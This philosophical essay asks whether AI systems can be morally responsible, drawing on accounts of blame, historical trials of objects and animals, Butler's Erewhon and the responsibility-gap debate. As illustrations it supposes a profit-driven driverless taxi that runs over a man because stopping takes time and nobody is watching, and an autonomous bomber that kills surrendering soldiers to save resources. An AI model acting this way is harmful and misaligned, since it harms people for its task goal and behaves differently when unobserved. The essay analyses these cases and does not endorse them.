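# Whether AI Systems Themselves Can Be Morally Responsible, and Why Most Philosophers Say No

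## What it means to hold an AI system responsible

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, people usually look for someone to blame among its designers, sellers or users. Moral philosophers have also asked whether the system itself could be to blame. Most who write on the question say no, often in a sentence or two, while a few say yes in some limited sense. Both sides rely on distinctions that philosophers first drew for humans, and a hypothetical accident can show why those distinctions matter.

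Suppose a driverless taxi turns at a junction after dark. Its software classifies a woman on the crossing as a shadow, so the car does not brake, and it hits her and breaks her leg. The questions of what caused the injury, who must pay for it, and who is to blame may have different answers.

The taxi caused the injury, together with the darkness, the camera and the software, but causing an injury is not enough to make something blameworthy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes, a young child can bring about a bad outcome without being morally responsible for it, and so can an adult who flips a switch with no reason to expect the explosion that follows.

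Compensation is largely a matter for law and insurance, and can be paid even if nobody did anything wrong. Williams (2022), in *Can Machines Be Morally Responsible?*, suggests attaching a liability fund to an AI system to compensate the people it harms, and leaves open whether the makers, the users or both should pay into it. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that societies already divide responsibility for ordinary cars. The maker is responsible for technical safety, the driver for the driving, the mechanic for maintenance and the public authorities for the roads. When a taxi has no driver, nobody is obviously responsible for the driving. Problems like this led philosophers to worry about a "responsibility gap", a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but nobody meets the conditions.

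To be morally responsible is to be a fitting target of praise or blame for what one has done. The subject here is blame, which philosophers write about far more than praise, partly because blame often brings sanctions. Blameworthiness is moral responsibility for something bad. Someone can be blameworthy even if nobody blames them, like a thief whom nobody suspects. The word "responsibility" can also mean a duty, as when an engineer says that the taxi has a responsibility to give way at crossings. A machine can have a responsibility in this sense without being to blame when it fails.

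### Three senses of responsibility

Blame takes more than one form, and the forms may require different things of their target. The modern discussion starts from Gary Watson's paper "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Responsibility* calls the "watershed piece". Susan Wolf had argued that tracing a bad act to a person's own values gives only a superficial assessment of that person. Watson replied that such assessments, which he called attributability, are central to ethical life. He distinguished them from accountability, the practice of demanding certain conduct from one another and responding adversely to those who fall short. David Shoemaker later added answerability. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), he argued that a complete theory of responsibility needs all three.

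Attributability is the sense of responsibility in which an act shows something morally good or bad about the agent, such as cruelty. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, illustrate it with two people who step on your foot, one because somebody pushed her and the other because she wants to hurt you. The pain is the same, but only the second person could fittingly be called cruel. The taxi at the crossing seems more like the woman who was pushed, since misreading a camera image reveals a defect rather than anything like a vice. Altehenger and colleagues also imagine a harder case, in which a taxi whose main goal is profit drives over a man lying in a dark lane because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. They hold that such a machine can literally lack good will. Anyone who disagrees has to explain why "ruthless" would be true of a human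 driver who did the same thing for the same reason, but only a figure of speech when applied to the car.

Answerability is the sense of responsibility in which others can ask an agent to explain and justify what it did. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's paper of the same title, uses a person's height to illustrate its limits. "Why are you so short?" can be a request for an explanation, but it makes no sense as a request for a justification, because height does not reflect anyone's judgement about what there is reason to do. Asking the taxi "Why didn't you brake?" is ambiguous in the same way. An engineer can find out from the log why the car kept moving. The injured woman wants to know what considerations were supposed to make it acceptable to keep moving, and the log of a misclassified image contains none. Giving the taxi a voice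 that produced a plausible defence would not help, because on Smith's account the agent must have had reasons, even if it does not remember them or never reflected on them.

Accountability is the sense in which others may sanction an agent, or impose a burden on it, for what it did. Watson thought accountability raises a question of fairness that attributability does not. A man whose wretched upbringing made it overwhelmingly hard to learn respect for others may really be cruel, but it may still be unfair to treat him as harshly as someone who had every advantage. The taxi raises an earlier question, which is whether it can be sanctioned at all. Its operator can take it off the road, retrain its software or scrap it, but these measures cost the operator money, and it is far from obvious that they make the taxi any worse off.

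Philosophers disagree about whether something can be responsible in one of these senses but not the others, and the answer affects whether machines can be responsible. Shoemaker's evidence includes a mother who judges her serial-killer son worthless but cannot stop caring about him. He thinks her care reflects on who she is, although it would be pointless to demand her reasons for it. Smith replies that the mother's shared history with her son does give her reasons, but concedes that she sees no rational way to settle the disagreement over such cases. Smith herself holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. If she is right, a taxi that cannot sensibly be asked to justify its actions is not responsible at all, even if we call it ruthless. On Shoemaker's division, the profit-seeking taxi could be blameworthy in the attributability sense even though nobody has grounds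 to question or punish it.

Writers on AI do not always specify which sense of responsibility they mean. Altehenger and colleagues note that Solum (1992) and Sparrow (2007) mainly asked whether AI systems can deserve punishment, whereas Kiener (2022) meant an obligation to explain and justify. They limit their own claim to attributability and say it does not justify punishment. Someone could accept that claim and also agree with Sparrow that punishing a machine makes no sense.

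### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions on responsibility. The agent must have had control over what it did, and it must have known what it was doing, or at least should have known.

One familiar account of control requires the ability to do otherwise. A machine that runs fixed code seems to fail this requirement, but human beings may fail it too, if the laws of nature and the distant past settle everything they do. Harry Frankfurt challenged the requirement in 1969 with an imaginary case. Black wants Jones to perform some action and is ready to interfere with his deliberation if Jones shows any sign of deciding against it. Jones performs the action on his own, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics dispute whether the case removes every alternative, but it persuaded many philosophers to focus more on the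 process that actually produced an act and less on what else was possible.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built the most influential account of this kind, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They ask whether the process behind an act has reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons for and against an act and to act accordingly. A hypnotised person fails the test because he would do the same thing whatever reasons there were. A driverless taxi does better, since it slows for a cyclist and carries on when the road is clear. Williams adds that sophisticated AI systems can weigh reasons against each other and learn to pick out reasons that nobody explicitly programmed into them. But Fischer and Ravizza also require that the responses form an intelligible pattern and that the process can register moral reasons. The fact that a taxi brakes for pedestrians doesn't settle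 whether anything in it responds to the wrongness of hitting them.

The person who flips the switch is excused because they fail the knowledge condition. The taxi in the accident at the crossing clearly fails it too, because its software contained no representation of a woman at all. The imagined taxi in the dark lane detects the man and infers that driving over him is the quickest way on. But it may not grasp the moral significance of doing so, and many philosophers count that understanding as part of the knowledge a responsible agent needs.

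Not everyone accepts these conditions in full. Some philosophers, known as attributionists, hold people responsible for whatever reveals their moral outlook, and several of them deny that the agent must have had control over it or been able to see that it was wrong. On their view, the requirements for responsibility are less demanding for human beings, and possibly for machines as well.

Toddlers and most animals can act without being morally responsible for what they do. A toddler who throws a cup may mean to throw it and may know that it will hit the floor. A dog that bites a visitor to protect a bone has something like a purpose. People stop them and scold them, but few would say that either had done a moral wrong. The usual explanation comes from P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) and, in terms Watson later supplied, distinguishes having an excuse from being exempt.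 Others can demand decent behaviour from a person with an excuse, but the person did not violate that demand on this occasion, as when a driver could not have seen the cyclist. An exempt agent is one from whom nobody can reasonably demand decent behaviour at all. Strawson observed that people take a more detached attitude towards exempt agents and treat them as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained".

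Both descriptions could apply to the taxi, but excusing it because of ice on its camera would imply that it is the kind of thing that is normally responsible. Most philosophers who reject machine responsibility think the taxi is exempt, as a toddler is. The comparison is only partial, because this kind of exemption rests on missing capacities, which toddlers later acquire.

### Acting, acting morally and mattering morally

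The toddler and the dog are what philosophers call intentional agents, meaning that they act on states that work as beliefs and goals. Much of the resistance to machine responsibility comes from a sense that a machine does not really act, but intentional agency is a modest standard. Altehenger and colleagues consider the objection that a taxi has no beliefs because its internal representations play no part in producing speech. They reply that this rule would also deny beliefs to human infants, most animals and adults with severe aphasia, who have lost the use of language. They attribute a mind to the taxi only in a minimal sense, without consciousness or emotion, and even that is contested.

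A moral agent is an agent that others can also hold to moral standards and that can therefore do right or wrong. Müller notes that several authors writing about AI borrow the word "agent" from software engineering and call a system an "artificial moral agent" without implying that it has any responsibilities. He describes James Moor's scale, which has four levels. The lowest contains machines whose use merely has ethical effects, such as robot jockeys. The second contains machines with safe behaviour built in, such as an autopilot, and the third contains machines that calculate with explicit ethical quantities. The highest is the full ethical agent, which makes ethical judgements and can generally justify them, as an average adult human can. A carefully designed taxi is on the same level as the autopilot. Computing expected harm before each manoeuvre would move it up a level but would not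 yet make it something that one could blame.

Moral agency also differs from having a welfare that matters morally. Philosophers call a being with such a welfare a moral patient, and Müller writes that agents have responsibilities while patients have rights. A simple animal that can feel pain but cannot make justified choices is a patient but not an agent. Philosophers have normally assumed that every moral agent is also a patient. A machine that could understand moral reasons but could not suffer would challenge that assumption, though one could also use the assumption to argue that such a machine is not responsible.

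### No present system, or no possible system

"AI systems cannot be morally responsible" can mean that no system in use today meets the conditions for moral responsibility, or it can mean the much stronger claim that no artificial system ever could.

Müller made the weaker kind of claim in 2020, when he wrote that the notion of full artificial moral agents may describe a "currently" empty set. A claim like that is about the abilities of particular machines, so it has to be checked again when the machines change. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä make the stronger claim in a 2019 paper, quoted by Altehenger and colleagues, that robots "are not and will not be" fit for moral responsibility. They present this as a conceptual point about all robots, based on the fact that other agents design and program them. Evidence about how well robots perform, now or in the future, could therefore neither support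 nor refute it. Whether they are right depends on whether being designed in this way rules out responsibility.

Williams rejects the stronger claim. Williams thinks an AI system may one day meet all the criteria, at least as far as anyone can tell in practice, and that being artificial would not by itself be a reason to withhold responsibility from it. A valid reason would be evidence that the system could not understand what morality requires, or could not make choices in the relevant way.

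Many arguments do not by themselves establish either that no existing AI system is responsible or that none could be. For example, the claim that only a being with feelings can be responsible leaves open whether a machine could have feelings. Adding the premise that no machine could have them rules out every possible AI system, while adding that no machine has them now rules out only existing systems. Writers who move from "is not" to "cannot be" without a premise of the first kind have left out a step.

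Even if a machine were responsible for a harm, that alone would not clear its makers. Altehenger and colleagues say their view allows designers or users to be blameworthy too, and Williams expects shared responsibility to remain even if AI systems become responsible agents. Blaming one party more does not require blaming another less. Christopher Kutz gives the example of the Allied bombing of Dresden in the Second World War, which involved far more aircraft than were needed to destroy the city. Each pilot could plausibly say that his own bombs made no difference, but Kutz argues that each is still accountable for the intentions with which he took part. If the taxi company knew that its cameras failed after dark and sent the cars out anyway, it is to blame for the woman's broken leg, even if the taxi is too.

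## Objects, animals and machines held responsible before AI

Long before computers, courts tried objects and animals for harm they had done. The people who ran these trials often had purposes other than blame, such as cleansing a city or paying for prayers, so the trials are weaker precedents for blaming a machine than they can look.

### Objects that had killed someone

In ancient Athens, a court near the Prytaneum, which housed the city's common hearth, heard cases in which an object or animal had killed someone, or in which nobody could find the killer. *The Prosecution and Punishment of Animals and Lifeless Things*, an early twentieth-century article in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, reconstructs the procedure from Greek authors. Plato's version of the law, which drew on Athenian practice, required the dead person's nearest relative to appoint a neighbour as judge and then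 cast the guilty object beyond the border.

Other Greek cities did similar things. Pausanias, a Greek travel writer, tells of a man on the island of Thasos who every night whipped a bronze statue of his dead enemy, the athlete Theagenes. Eventually the statue fell on him and killed him. His sons prosecuted it for murder, and the Thasians found it guilty and threw it into the sea. Their crops then failed until some fishermen hauled the statue up in a net and the Thasians put it back.

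The article explains such trials mainly by pollution. The Greeks thought that a killing, deliberate or not, polluted the community, and that plague or drought would follow unless somebody or something was punished for it. On this account, the oldest trials probably arose from a belief that objects were alive and responsible, but by the historical period the trials had become ceremonies. Another story from Pausanias supports this reading. At Olympia, a small boy playing under a bronze ox stood up suddenly, broke his head on its belly and died. The local people planned to put the ox on trial, but an oracle told them to leave it alone and perform the purification customary for a man accused of involuntary homicide, so a ritual could evidently replace a conviction.

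In *Processo agli oggetti, agli animali e contro ignoti, in Grecia*, Lionetti (2026) thinks that scholars have wrongly dismissed the Athenian court as minor. On this interpretation, the Greeks could impute an act to something non-human because of *thymos* (roughly, spirit or passion), which would make the trials more than a cleansing ritual. Even so, a court can charge a stone with a death without thinking that the stone knew what it was doing or could have held back.

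The orator Antiphon wrote speeches about a boy killed by a javelin that a youth threw while practising in the gymnasium. According to the law review article, the question was whether the boy, the youth or the javelin was to blame, and the statesman Pericles once spent a whole day arguing about a similar question with the philosopher Protagoras. If neither the boy nor the youth was at fault, only the javelin was left to blame. Athens had a court for such cases, where a modern philosopher might see a responsibility gap.

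English law had a comparable institution, the deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God". If an animal or a movable object caused a death, its owner forfeited it to the Crown, or to a local lord or bishop who held the right. The legal historian Sara M. Butler explains in *Carts, Ships, and Trains* (2020) that officials were supposed to sell the deodand and give the money to pious causes. Horses were the most common deodands, but the law also covered carts, ships and a pot of scalding water into which a child had fallen.

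In 1845 Lord Campbell introduced a bill to abolish deodands, objects forfeited to the Crown because they had caused a death. He told the House of Lords that the law had never been a way of punishing the owner. In his example, as reported in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Crown took Campbell's sword even if another man had taken it without permission and killed someone with it. The money from forfeited objects had originally paid for masses for the soul of the dead person, who had died without time to prepare, so on this account the law was not punishing the object either.

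In practice a coroner's jury decided which object had caused a death and how much that object was worth, and jurors used this freedom for their own ends. In 1386 a ten-year-old boy had an epileptic seizure on a ship at Boston in Lincolnshire, fell, and smashed his head on the rocks beside it. Instead of forfeiting the ship, the jurors blamed the rocks, which they valued at fourpence. Sara Butler reads verdicts like this as attempts to save owners from ruin. In another case, a servant drowned with £50 in the lining of his shirt, and the bishop of Ely's officials claimed the money. Butler thinks they falsely named it as the cause of death so that the bishop could keep it. A reader commented on her article that £50 in silver would have weighed about fifty pounds, which is more than enough to drown a man.

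By the nineteenth century, juries were using deodands against negligent companies. Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* describes a railway crash at Sonning on Christmas Eve 1841, when a train hit a landslide and nine people died. The jury imposed a deodand of £1,000 and attached "great blame" to the company for putting third-class passengers close to the engine, where the heavy goods in the rest of the train crushed their coaches. A deodand was formally a claim on a thing, but these jurors were plainly blaming the people who had arranged the train. Campbell complained that such juries perverted the law, because they found a deodand only where they thought the owner was at fault.

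Kirton-Darling sees the deodand as a flexible tool for managing risk in a local community, and notes that the proceeds sometimes went to the bereaved. In 1837 a stuntman died when his parachute failed to open, and the Treasury gave the forfeited parachute to a fund for his widow. Historians still dispute the custom's origins, which some connect with biblical or Greek law and others with the Anglo-Saxon practice in which a killer paid the victim's family to avert vengeance. Parliament abolished deodands from 1 September 1846 and in the same year gave relatives the right to claim damages, so a railway could be made to pay for a death without a finding against its locomotive.

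### Animals in court

In continental Europe, records of animal trials begin in the ninth century, and *Crimes against Reproduction* places the peak of the trials between the fifteenth and the seventeenth. Ordinary criminal courts tried domestic animals and usually executed those they found guilty. Mental Floss, a popular magazine, describes a pig in Falaise, France, that appeared in court wearing a jacket and gloves. The authorities mutilated its face and legs to match the wounds found on an infant, then hanged it.

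Church courts handled cases against pests, because nobody could arrest them. In 1545 the wine-growers of St Julien, in south-eastern France, brought a complaint against the weevils in their vineyards, and a procurator and an advocate defended the weevils. The court recommended public prayers and processions, and the insects disappeared. When they returned in 1587, the authorities tried them again and finally set aside a plot of land for their sole use. The weevils' advocate objected, but the court overruled him. Times Higher Education's *Insects and animals felt the weight of medieval law* repeats the story of a French jurist who made his name defending the rats of Autun by arguing that they had failed to appear in court because cats had threatened them on the way.

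The historian Peter Dinzelbacher (2002) observes in *Animal Trials* that both educated and ordinary people considered such lawsuits perfectly reasonable. Földvári, who summarised the article in Hungarian, traces them to the spread of written law, which strengthened central government. No court could pass or carry out a sentence without a lawful procedure, and people assumed that one law bound everyone and everything, so criminal law came to cover animals as well. Other researchers point to the belief that God had ranked all creatures, so that an animal that harmed a human being upset the ranking and a trial restored it. The criminologist Piers Beirne, quoted in CASE, distrusts all such general explanations, because the purpose of a given trial, if it had one, would have varied with the time, the country and the religion.

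Some experts in church law objected to the trials while they were still going on. According to the law review article, they argued that the authority to punish presupposed a contract between God, who had made the law, and the creatures subject to it. Most animals, they reasoned, lacked the intelligence to enter such a contract, so it was unjust to try them. This is close to the modern view that animals are exempt from blame. The trials therefore don't show that medieval people agreed that a pig could be guilty.

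### The sick man in *Erewhon*

Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains a trial and, in separate chapters, a long argument about machines. Its narrator crosses the mountains of a British colony and finds a country that punishes people for being ill and treats crime as an illness. His host, a notorious swindler, receives only kindness. In the terms P. F. Strawson used ninety years later, the Erewhonians manage and cure their fraudsters and reserve their resentment for the sick.

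The chapter *Some Erewhonian Trials* describes the trial of a twenty-three-year-old man for pulmonary consumption (tuberculosis). His lawyer argues that he is faking the illness to cheat an insurance company. A finding of fraud would have sent him to hospital rather than prison. But the prisoner coughs throughout the trial and can hardly stand, and the jury convicts him in about ten minutes. The judge notes a conviction for aggravated bronchitis the year before and fourteen earlier prison terms, and sentences him to hard labour for life, with two tablespoonfuls of castor oil a day.

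The prisoner has evidently pleaded that his parents were unhealthy and that a severe accident in childhood ruined his constitution. The judge refuses to consider this, because he says questions about origins would never end and would eventually place all the guilt on the first living cell or on "the elementary gases". He cares only whether the man is wicked, not how he became so. He concedes that the prisoner would never have offended if he had had healthy, prosperous parents and a careful upbringing. But he tells the prisoner that, whether or not the consumption is his fault, "it is a fault in you", and that the public needs protection from it.

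The satire works because much of this would sound ordinary at the trial of a thief. Courts do not normally trace a theft back to the thief's grandparents, and the judge is right that a search for ultimate causes has no obvious stopping point. But he ignores that the search can stop at what the accused person could control. A thief can usually recognise a reason not to steal and act on it, whereas the prisoner could not have cured his consumption by recognising a reason to be well. Calling the disease a fault in him does little to justify blame, since consumption is no more a vice than a misread camera image is.

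The judge in *Erewhon* sincerely believes that hurting the sick is the only way to stop sickness spreading, and that it spares others ten times as much suffering. The narrator says he could have understood a judge who acknowledged the prisoner's bad luck and regretted adding to his pain, but thought it necessary to protect society. Such a judge would be justifying the sentence by its effects. The judge in the novel also insists that the prisoner is guilty, and so claims what philosophers call basic desert, which means deserving blame or punishment simply because of what one did, not because of any good it would do.

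*Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'* (Atmore, 2014) describes how Butler's fictional Erewhonians answer anyone who complains that he did not choose his parents. They believe that the unborn pester couples into letting them be born. Once born, they must sign a document that makes them fully responsible for whatever happens to them, including illness. Butler is mocking the idea that people could choose their own starting point. Modern philosophers who deny that a designed system originates its own acts have to explain why humans, who did not choose their starting point either, are not also excused.

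### "The Book of the Machines"

Butler wrote about machines before he wrote about the sick. According to his preface to the revised edition, the first part of *Erewhon* he wrote was "Darwin among the Machines", a letter published in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius. The letter treats machines as a new kingdom of life, which has advanced from the lever to the engines of the steamship Great Eastern far faster than animals ever developed. Butler argues that human use has done for machines what natural selection did for animals. He concludes that people are creating their own successors, and will one day be to machines what horses and dogs now are to people. He ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, but he doesn't accuse machines of any wrong. He expects them to surpass people in self-control and to be free of sin and guilt.

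The novel expands the letter into three chapters called "The Book of the Machines", in which the narrator quotes a treatise by an early Erewhonian philosopher. The philosopher begins by arguing that someone who had seen the earth when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust, and who knew no science, would have said that nothing conscious could ever come out of it. Since consciousness did arise, the philosopher infers that new forms of it may arise in future, perhaps as different from an animal's mind as an animal's is from a plant's.

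He then compares rates of change. A mollusc has little consciousness, and machines may have little now, but he argues that they could still develop more. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and points out how far machines have come in the last thousand. In another twenty million years, they might go much further. The first step shows at most that conscious machines are possible. The second is meant to make them likely, but it assumes that a machine that gets faster or more powerful also gets closer to having a mind. A locomotive of 1870 was far stronger than one of 1830, but it wasn't obviously any closer to feeling something.

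Next the philosopher asks who can say that a steam engine has no kind of consciousness, and where anyone would draw the line. He says an eggshell is a device for holding an egg, just as an egg-cup is, although the hen makes one inside her body and a potter makes the other. He also says that a potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots towards the light with "low cunning". Atmore thinks Butler meant the potato to show the absurdity of inferring a conscious intention from any behaviour that serves a purpose. He adds that some recent philosophers, notably Daniel Dennett, would accept that it is useful to describe the potato as solving a problem, but not that the problem exists for the potato.

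The treatise also argues that people are like machines. A steam engine must move along the rails once its steam is up, and its driver, though he seems free to stop whenever he pleases, will choose to stop only where others have fixed a station for him or where something blocks the line. The philosopher concludes that people respond to their constitution and to the forces acting on them as regularly as machines do. He calls the human soul "a machine-made thing" because machines have shaped how people think and feel, and he claims that humanity would die out in six weeks without machines. If he is right, people and machines differ only in degree. He wants his country to stop all mechanical progress and destroy the improvements of the last three hundred years while it still can.

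A second Erewhonian writer defends the machines as extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies, and thinks that humans and their tools develop together. A Critical Posthumanism Network essay on the novel points out that both writers assume humans should control machines, but disagree about whether they can remain in control. On the second writer's view, a machine could hardly be to blame for anything, since nobody blames an arm separately from the person who swings it. This view is harder to apply to a driverless taxi than to a spade, because one first has to decide which person the taxi is an extension of.

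The Erewhonians sided with the first writer and gave up complex machinery, and when the narrator arrives, his pocket watch horrifies them. But they never put a machine on trial. The treatise recommends nipping the mischief "in the bud", so a harmless engine would have to go along with one that had killed its driver. The Erewhonians gave up machines because of what they might become, not because of anything the machines had done. The consumptive does stand trial, and the judge calls him wicked for a condition he could not control. Neither case is a precedent for holding a machine responsible for an act, and citing *Erewhon* as one conflates the two cases.

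The trial and the treatise raise a problem for anyone who wants to blame people but never machines. If causes produce human conduct as regularly as they produce a machine's, then the machine cannot be exempt merely because its actions were caused. One can conclude that both might be responsible or that neither is, or look for another difference between them, such as the ability to understand a moral reason. Butler doesn't say which he would choose. Atmore calls the book an exercise in irony and leaves open how seriously its author expected anyone to take it.

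Later fiction did put a robot on trial for its own alleged act. In Eando Binder's Adam Link stories, which began to appear in 1939, an intelligent robot is tried for killing the scientist who built it, although the death was an accident. Because the robot did not kill him, readers can think it innocent without deciding whether a robot that killed its maker on purpose would deserve blame.

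## How the responsibility gap argument rules out the machine

In a 2004 paper, Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would do harm for which neither their makers nor their users could fairly be blamed. He called this the responsibility gap. The Irish Times (2023) quotes John Danaher, a lecturer at the University of Galway, calling the paper "an obscure article in an obscure journal", but it started a debate about blaming machines that is still lively.

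In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias starts with machines that do not learn. An operating manual describes what such a machine will do, and so transfers control of it from the manufacturer to the user. Someone who burns the house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users have no reason to expect a candle to explode. But a manual cannot describe behaviour that a machine has yet to learn.

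Most of his examples are undramatic. In one, a lift in an office tower adapts to traffic, and one day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimize overall waiting time, but could not have predicted this wait, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. In another, a robot dog learns to gallop because galloping saves battery power, and it runs into a small child.

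Matthias gives technical reasons to expect more cases like these. A neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so nobody can inspect it to find what is missing. A system that learns by trial and error while in use will also make errors as part of learning, and a better programmer could not have removed them all. He concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them, and he thinks it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines.

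Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to war and drew a more drastic conclusion. He imagines an AI-directed aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The machine acts with full knowledge of the situation and for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but those reasons do not justify the killing. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges.

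Sparrow asks whether to put on trial the programmers, the officer who ordered the weapon's use, the robot itself, or nobody. He rules out the programmers because they built a system that was supposed to make its own choices. He rules out the officer because it becomes less fair to blame someone for a weapon's decisions as the weapon becomes more autonomous. He rules out the robot because it cannot suffer and so, in his view, cannot be punished. Since he also holds that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

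Matthias and Sparrow emphasise different things, but one argument captures most of what they share:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it.
2. The makers could not foresee or control what this machine did.
3. Neither could the users.
4. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. Therefore, nobody is responsible.

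Without premise 4, the argument shows only that no human being is responsible. Whether that is enough for a responsibility gap depends on how the gap is defined. In a footnote, Matthias sets aside whether artificial systems are really intelligent, because the responsibility gap "concerns the human part" of the relationship between people and machines. On that reading, there could be a gap even if premise 4 were false and the driverless taxi itself were responsible for hitting the woman.

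Sparrow says the relatives of dead soldiers are entitled to know who was responsible for the deaths and what reasons they had. If the robot were responsible, the relatives could be told so, and they could be told its reasons, since Sparrow stipulates that it had some. His case for keeping such weapons out of war therefore fails unless premise 4 is true.

Premise 4 is also in tension with Sparrow's grounds for excusing people. He argues that nobody else can be responsible for an autonomous agent's actions because they originate in the agent and reflect its own ends. But we would normally blame such an agent first. Sparrow is aware of this, and suggests that even very advanced AI would probably fall into a grey area between systems whose behaviour is determined and full moral agents. His argument then applies only to machines that are autonomous enough to relieve people of responsibility but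 not autonomous enough to bear it themselves, and it is not obvious that any machine could meet both conditions.

### How much space the machine gets

Sparrow does at least argue for premise 4. Later writers on the responsibility gap vary widely in how much they say about it. Five examples show this variation, but they are too few to establish how common each treatment is.

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, compares holding a computer responsible to the Persian king Xerxes having the sea whipped for bad weather. Goetze calls it "pointless theatre" unless the computer has something like an adult's intelligence, self-awareness and moral sensibility, and says that autonomous systems have no intentions, desires or psychological mechanisms that respond to moral reasons. The eleven-page paper spends about half a page on proposals to blame the computer, including a suggestion by Hellström (2012),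 in *On the moral responsibility of military robots*, that systems trained by reward and penalty might respond to something like praise and blame. Goetze replies that retraining a system is more like retraining a dangerous dog than like holding anyone responsible.

In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) discuss the option in one paragraph of a survey of proposed solutions. They say that nothing suggests computers could be genuine moral agents now or in the foreseeable future, and that machines that might qualify later would not close today's gaps. Yet their own solution depends on premise 4. They argue that a machine has no right to act freely because it cannot recognise the rights of others or be punished for violating them. On their account, it can only borrow its user's right to act, and the user takes on responsibility before the machine acts. If a machine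 could recognise others' rights and be punished for violating them, they would have to explain why it still needed to borrow its user's right to act.

*AI and Responsibility*, a 2024 article by Kiener, lists software engineers, testers, regulators, users and company executives among the people who might have to answer for a crash, but does not discuss whether the car itself might have to.

Some works discuss machine responsibility at greater length. A handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), has a section on whether AI can be morally responsible. It concludes that present systems cannot be, because people's reactions do not affect them physically or mentally, but it leaves open whether future ones could be. Porter's doctoral thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021), devotes most of a 27-page chapter to the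 question. Porter thinks that no current system is a moral agent, but that a future one that learned to act with genuine regard for others could bear some "minimal, marginal" responsibility.

It is harder to say what most philosophers think. The handbook chapter says the possibility of machine responsibility is "often either not taken seriously or overlooked", but its only example is Joanna Bryson, who insists that robots are only tools, and it cites no survey of philosophers. Altehenger and colleagues call their own defence of machine blameworthiness "admittedly surprising", so they evidently expected resistance.

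Yet they also name several predecessors. Migle Laukyte and Christian List compared AI systems with organised groups such as companies, and Daniel Tigard argued that AI systems can be blameworthy in the answerability sense. Luciano Floridi spread responsibility across networks of people and machines, although the responsibility he describes requires no fault and is closer to strict liability than to blame. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke add Lagioia and Sartor, and Simmler and Markwalder. Even Matthias returned to the subject in *From coder to creator* (2009), proposing five criteria under which a machine could bear responsibility in a purely legal sense.

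Some opponents of machine responsibility argue their case carefully and at length. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, which defends punishing certain future robots, cites writers who argue that robots could never understand what information means, or that they could only follow rules and never appreciate reasons.

The claim that most philosophers reject machine responsibility is therefore plausible, but it rests largely on the impressions of people who know the literature. It is safer when limited to existing machines, since Porter and the handbook chapter take the possibility seriously and still conclude that no present system qualifies. There is much less reason to think most philosophers believe no machine could ever qualify. Even Goetze, who is quite dismissive, accepts that an agent need not be human to belong to the moral community.

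### Why so few defend the premise

The question the debate set out to answer probably explains much of this. Porter begins from what she calls the Standard View, that only human beings are morally responsible for harm done by machines, and describes it as rooted in common sense. We can ask which engineers or executives should answer for a crash without considering whether the car is responsible, but saying that nobody at all is responsible implies that the car isn't either.

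Loose use of the word "responsibility" probably contributes too. Goetze complains that much of the literature on the gap conflates several senses of the word. But Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke worry that further distinctions may only add confusion, and they focus on accountability, which they explain as being blameworthy or punishable for a wrongful act. This makes it easy to reject every form of machine responsibility at once, although an argument against punishing a taxi does not address attributability.

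Finally, many of the reasons offered are about present technology. Goetze's main conclusion is that a system cannot be responsible "as the technology currently exists", and the paper appeared in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT. That restriction is reasonable in a paper about what to do when today's drones kill the wrong person. But a conclusion restricted in this way does not help Sparrow, whose imaginary bomber, unlike any weapon in 2007, has its own beliefs and values and can revise its beliefs in the light of experience. Showing that such a machine could not be responsible requires an argument that does not depend on what existing machines lack.

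### Too many responsible people

Kiener thinks the argument goes wrong much earlier, in its treatment of people. He claims that when AI causes harm, responsibility is usually abundant, with more responsible people than anyone can deal with.

By responsibility he means answerability, and he proposes a sufficient condition for it. A person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault. He calls this strict moral answerability and distinguishes it from strict liability in law, under which a person can be punished or made to pay compensation even if they took every precaution.

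Kiener takes his central case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every reasonable care runs over a child through bad luck. It would be appalling if he dismissed this as an unlucky event that had nothing to do with him. Kiener explains why with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner: when we fail to act on a reason, it remains as a reason to do the next best thing. The driver could not avoid hitting the child, so he now owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he had taken care. Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive. David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgement the driver made.

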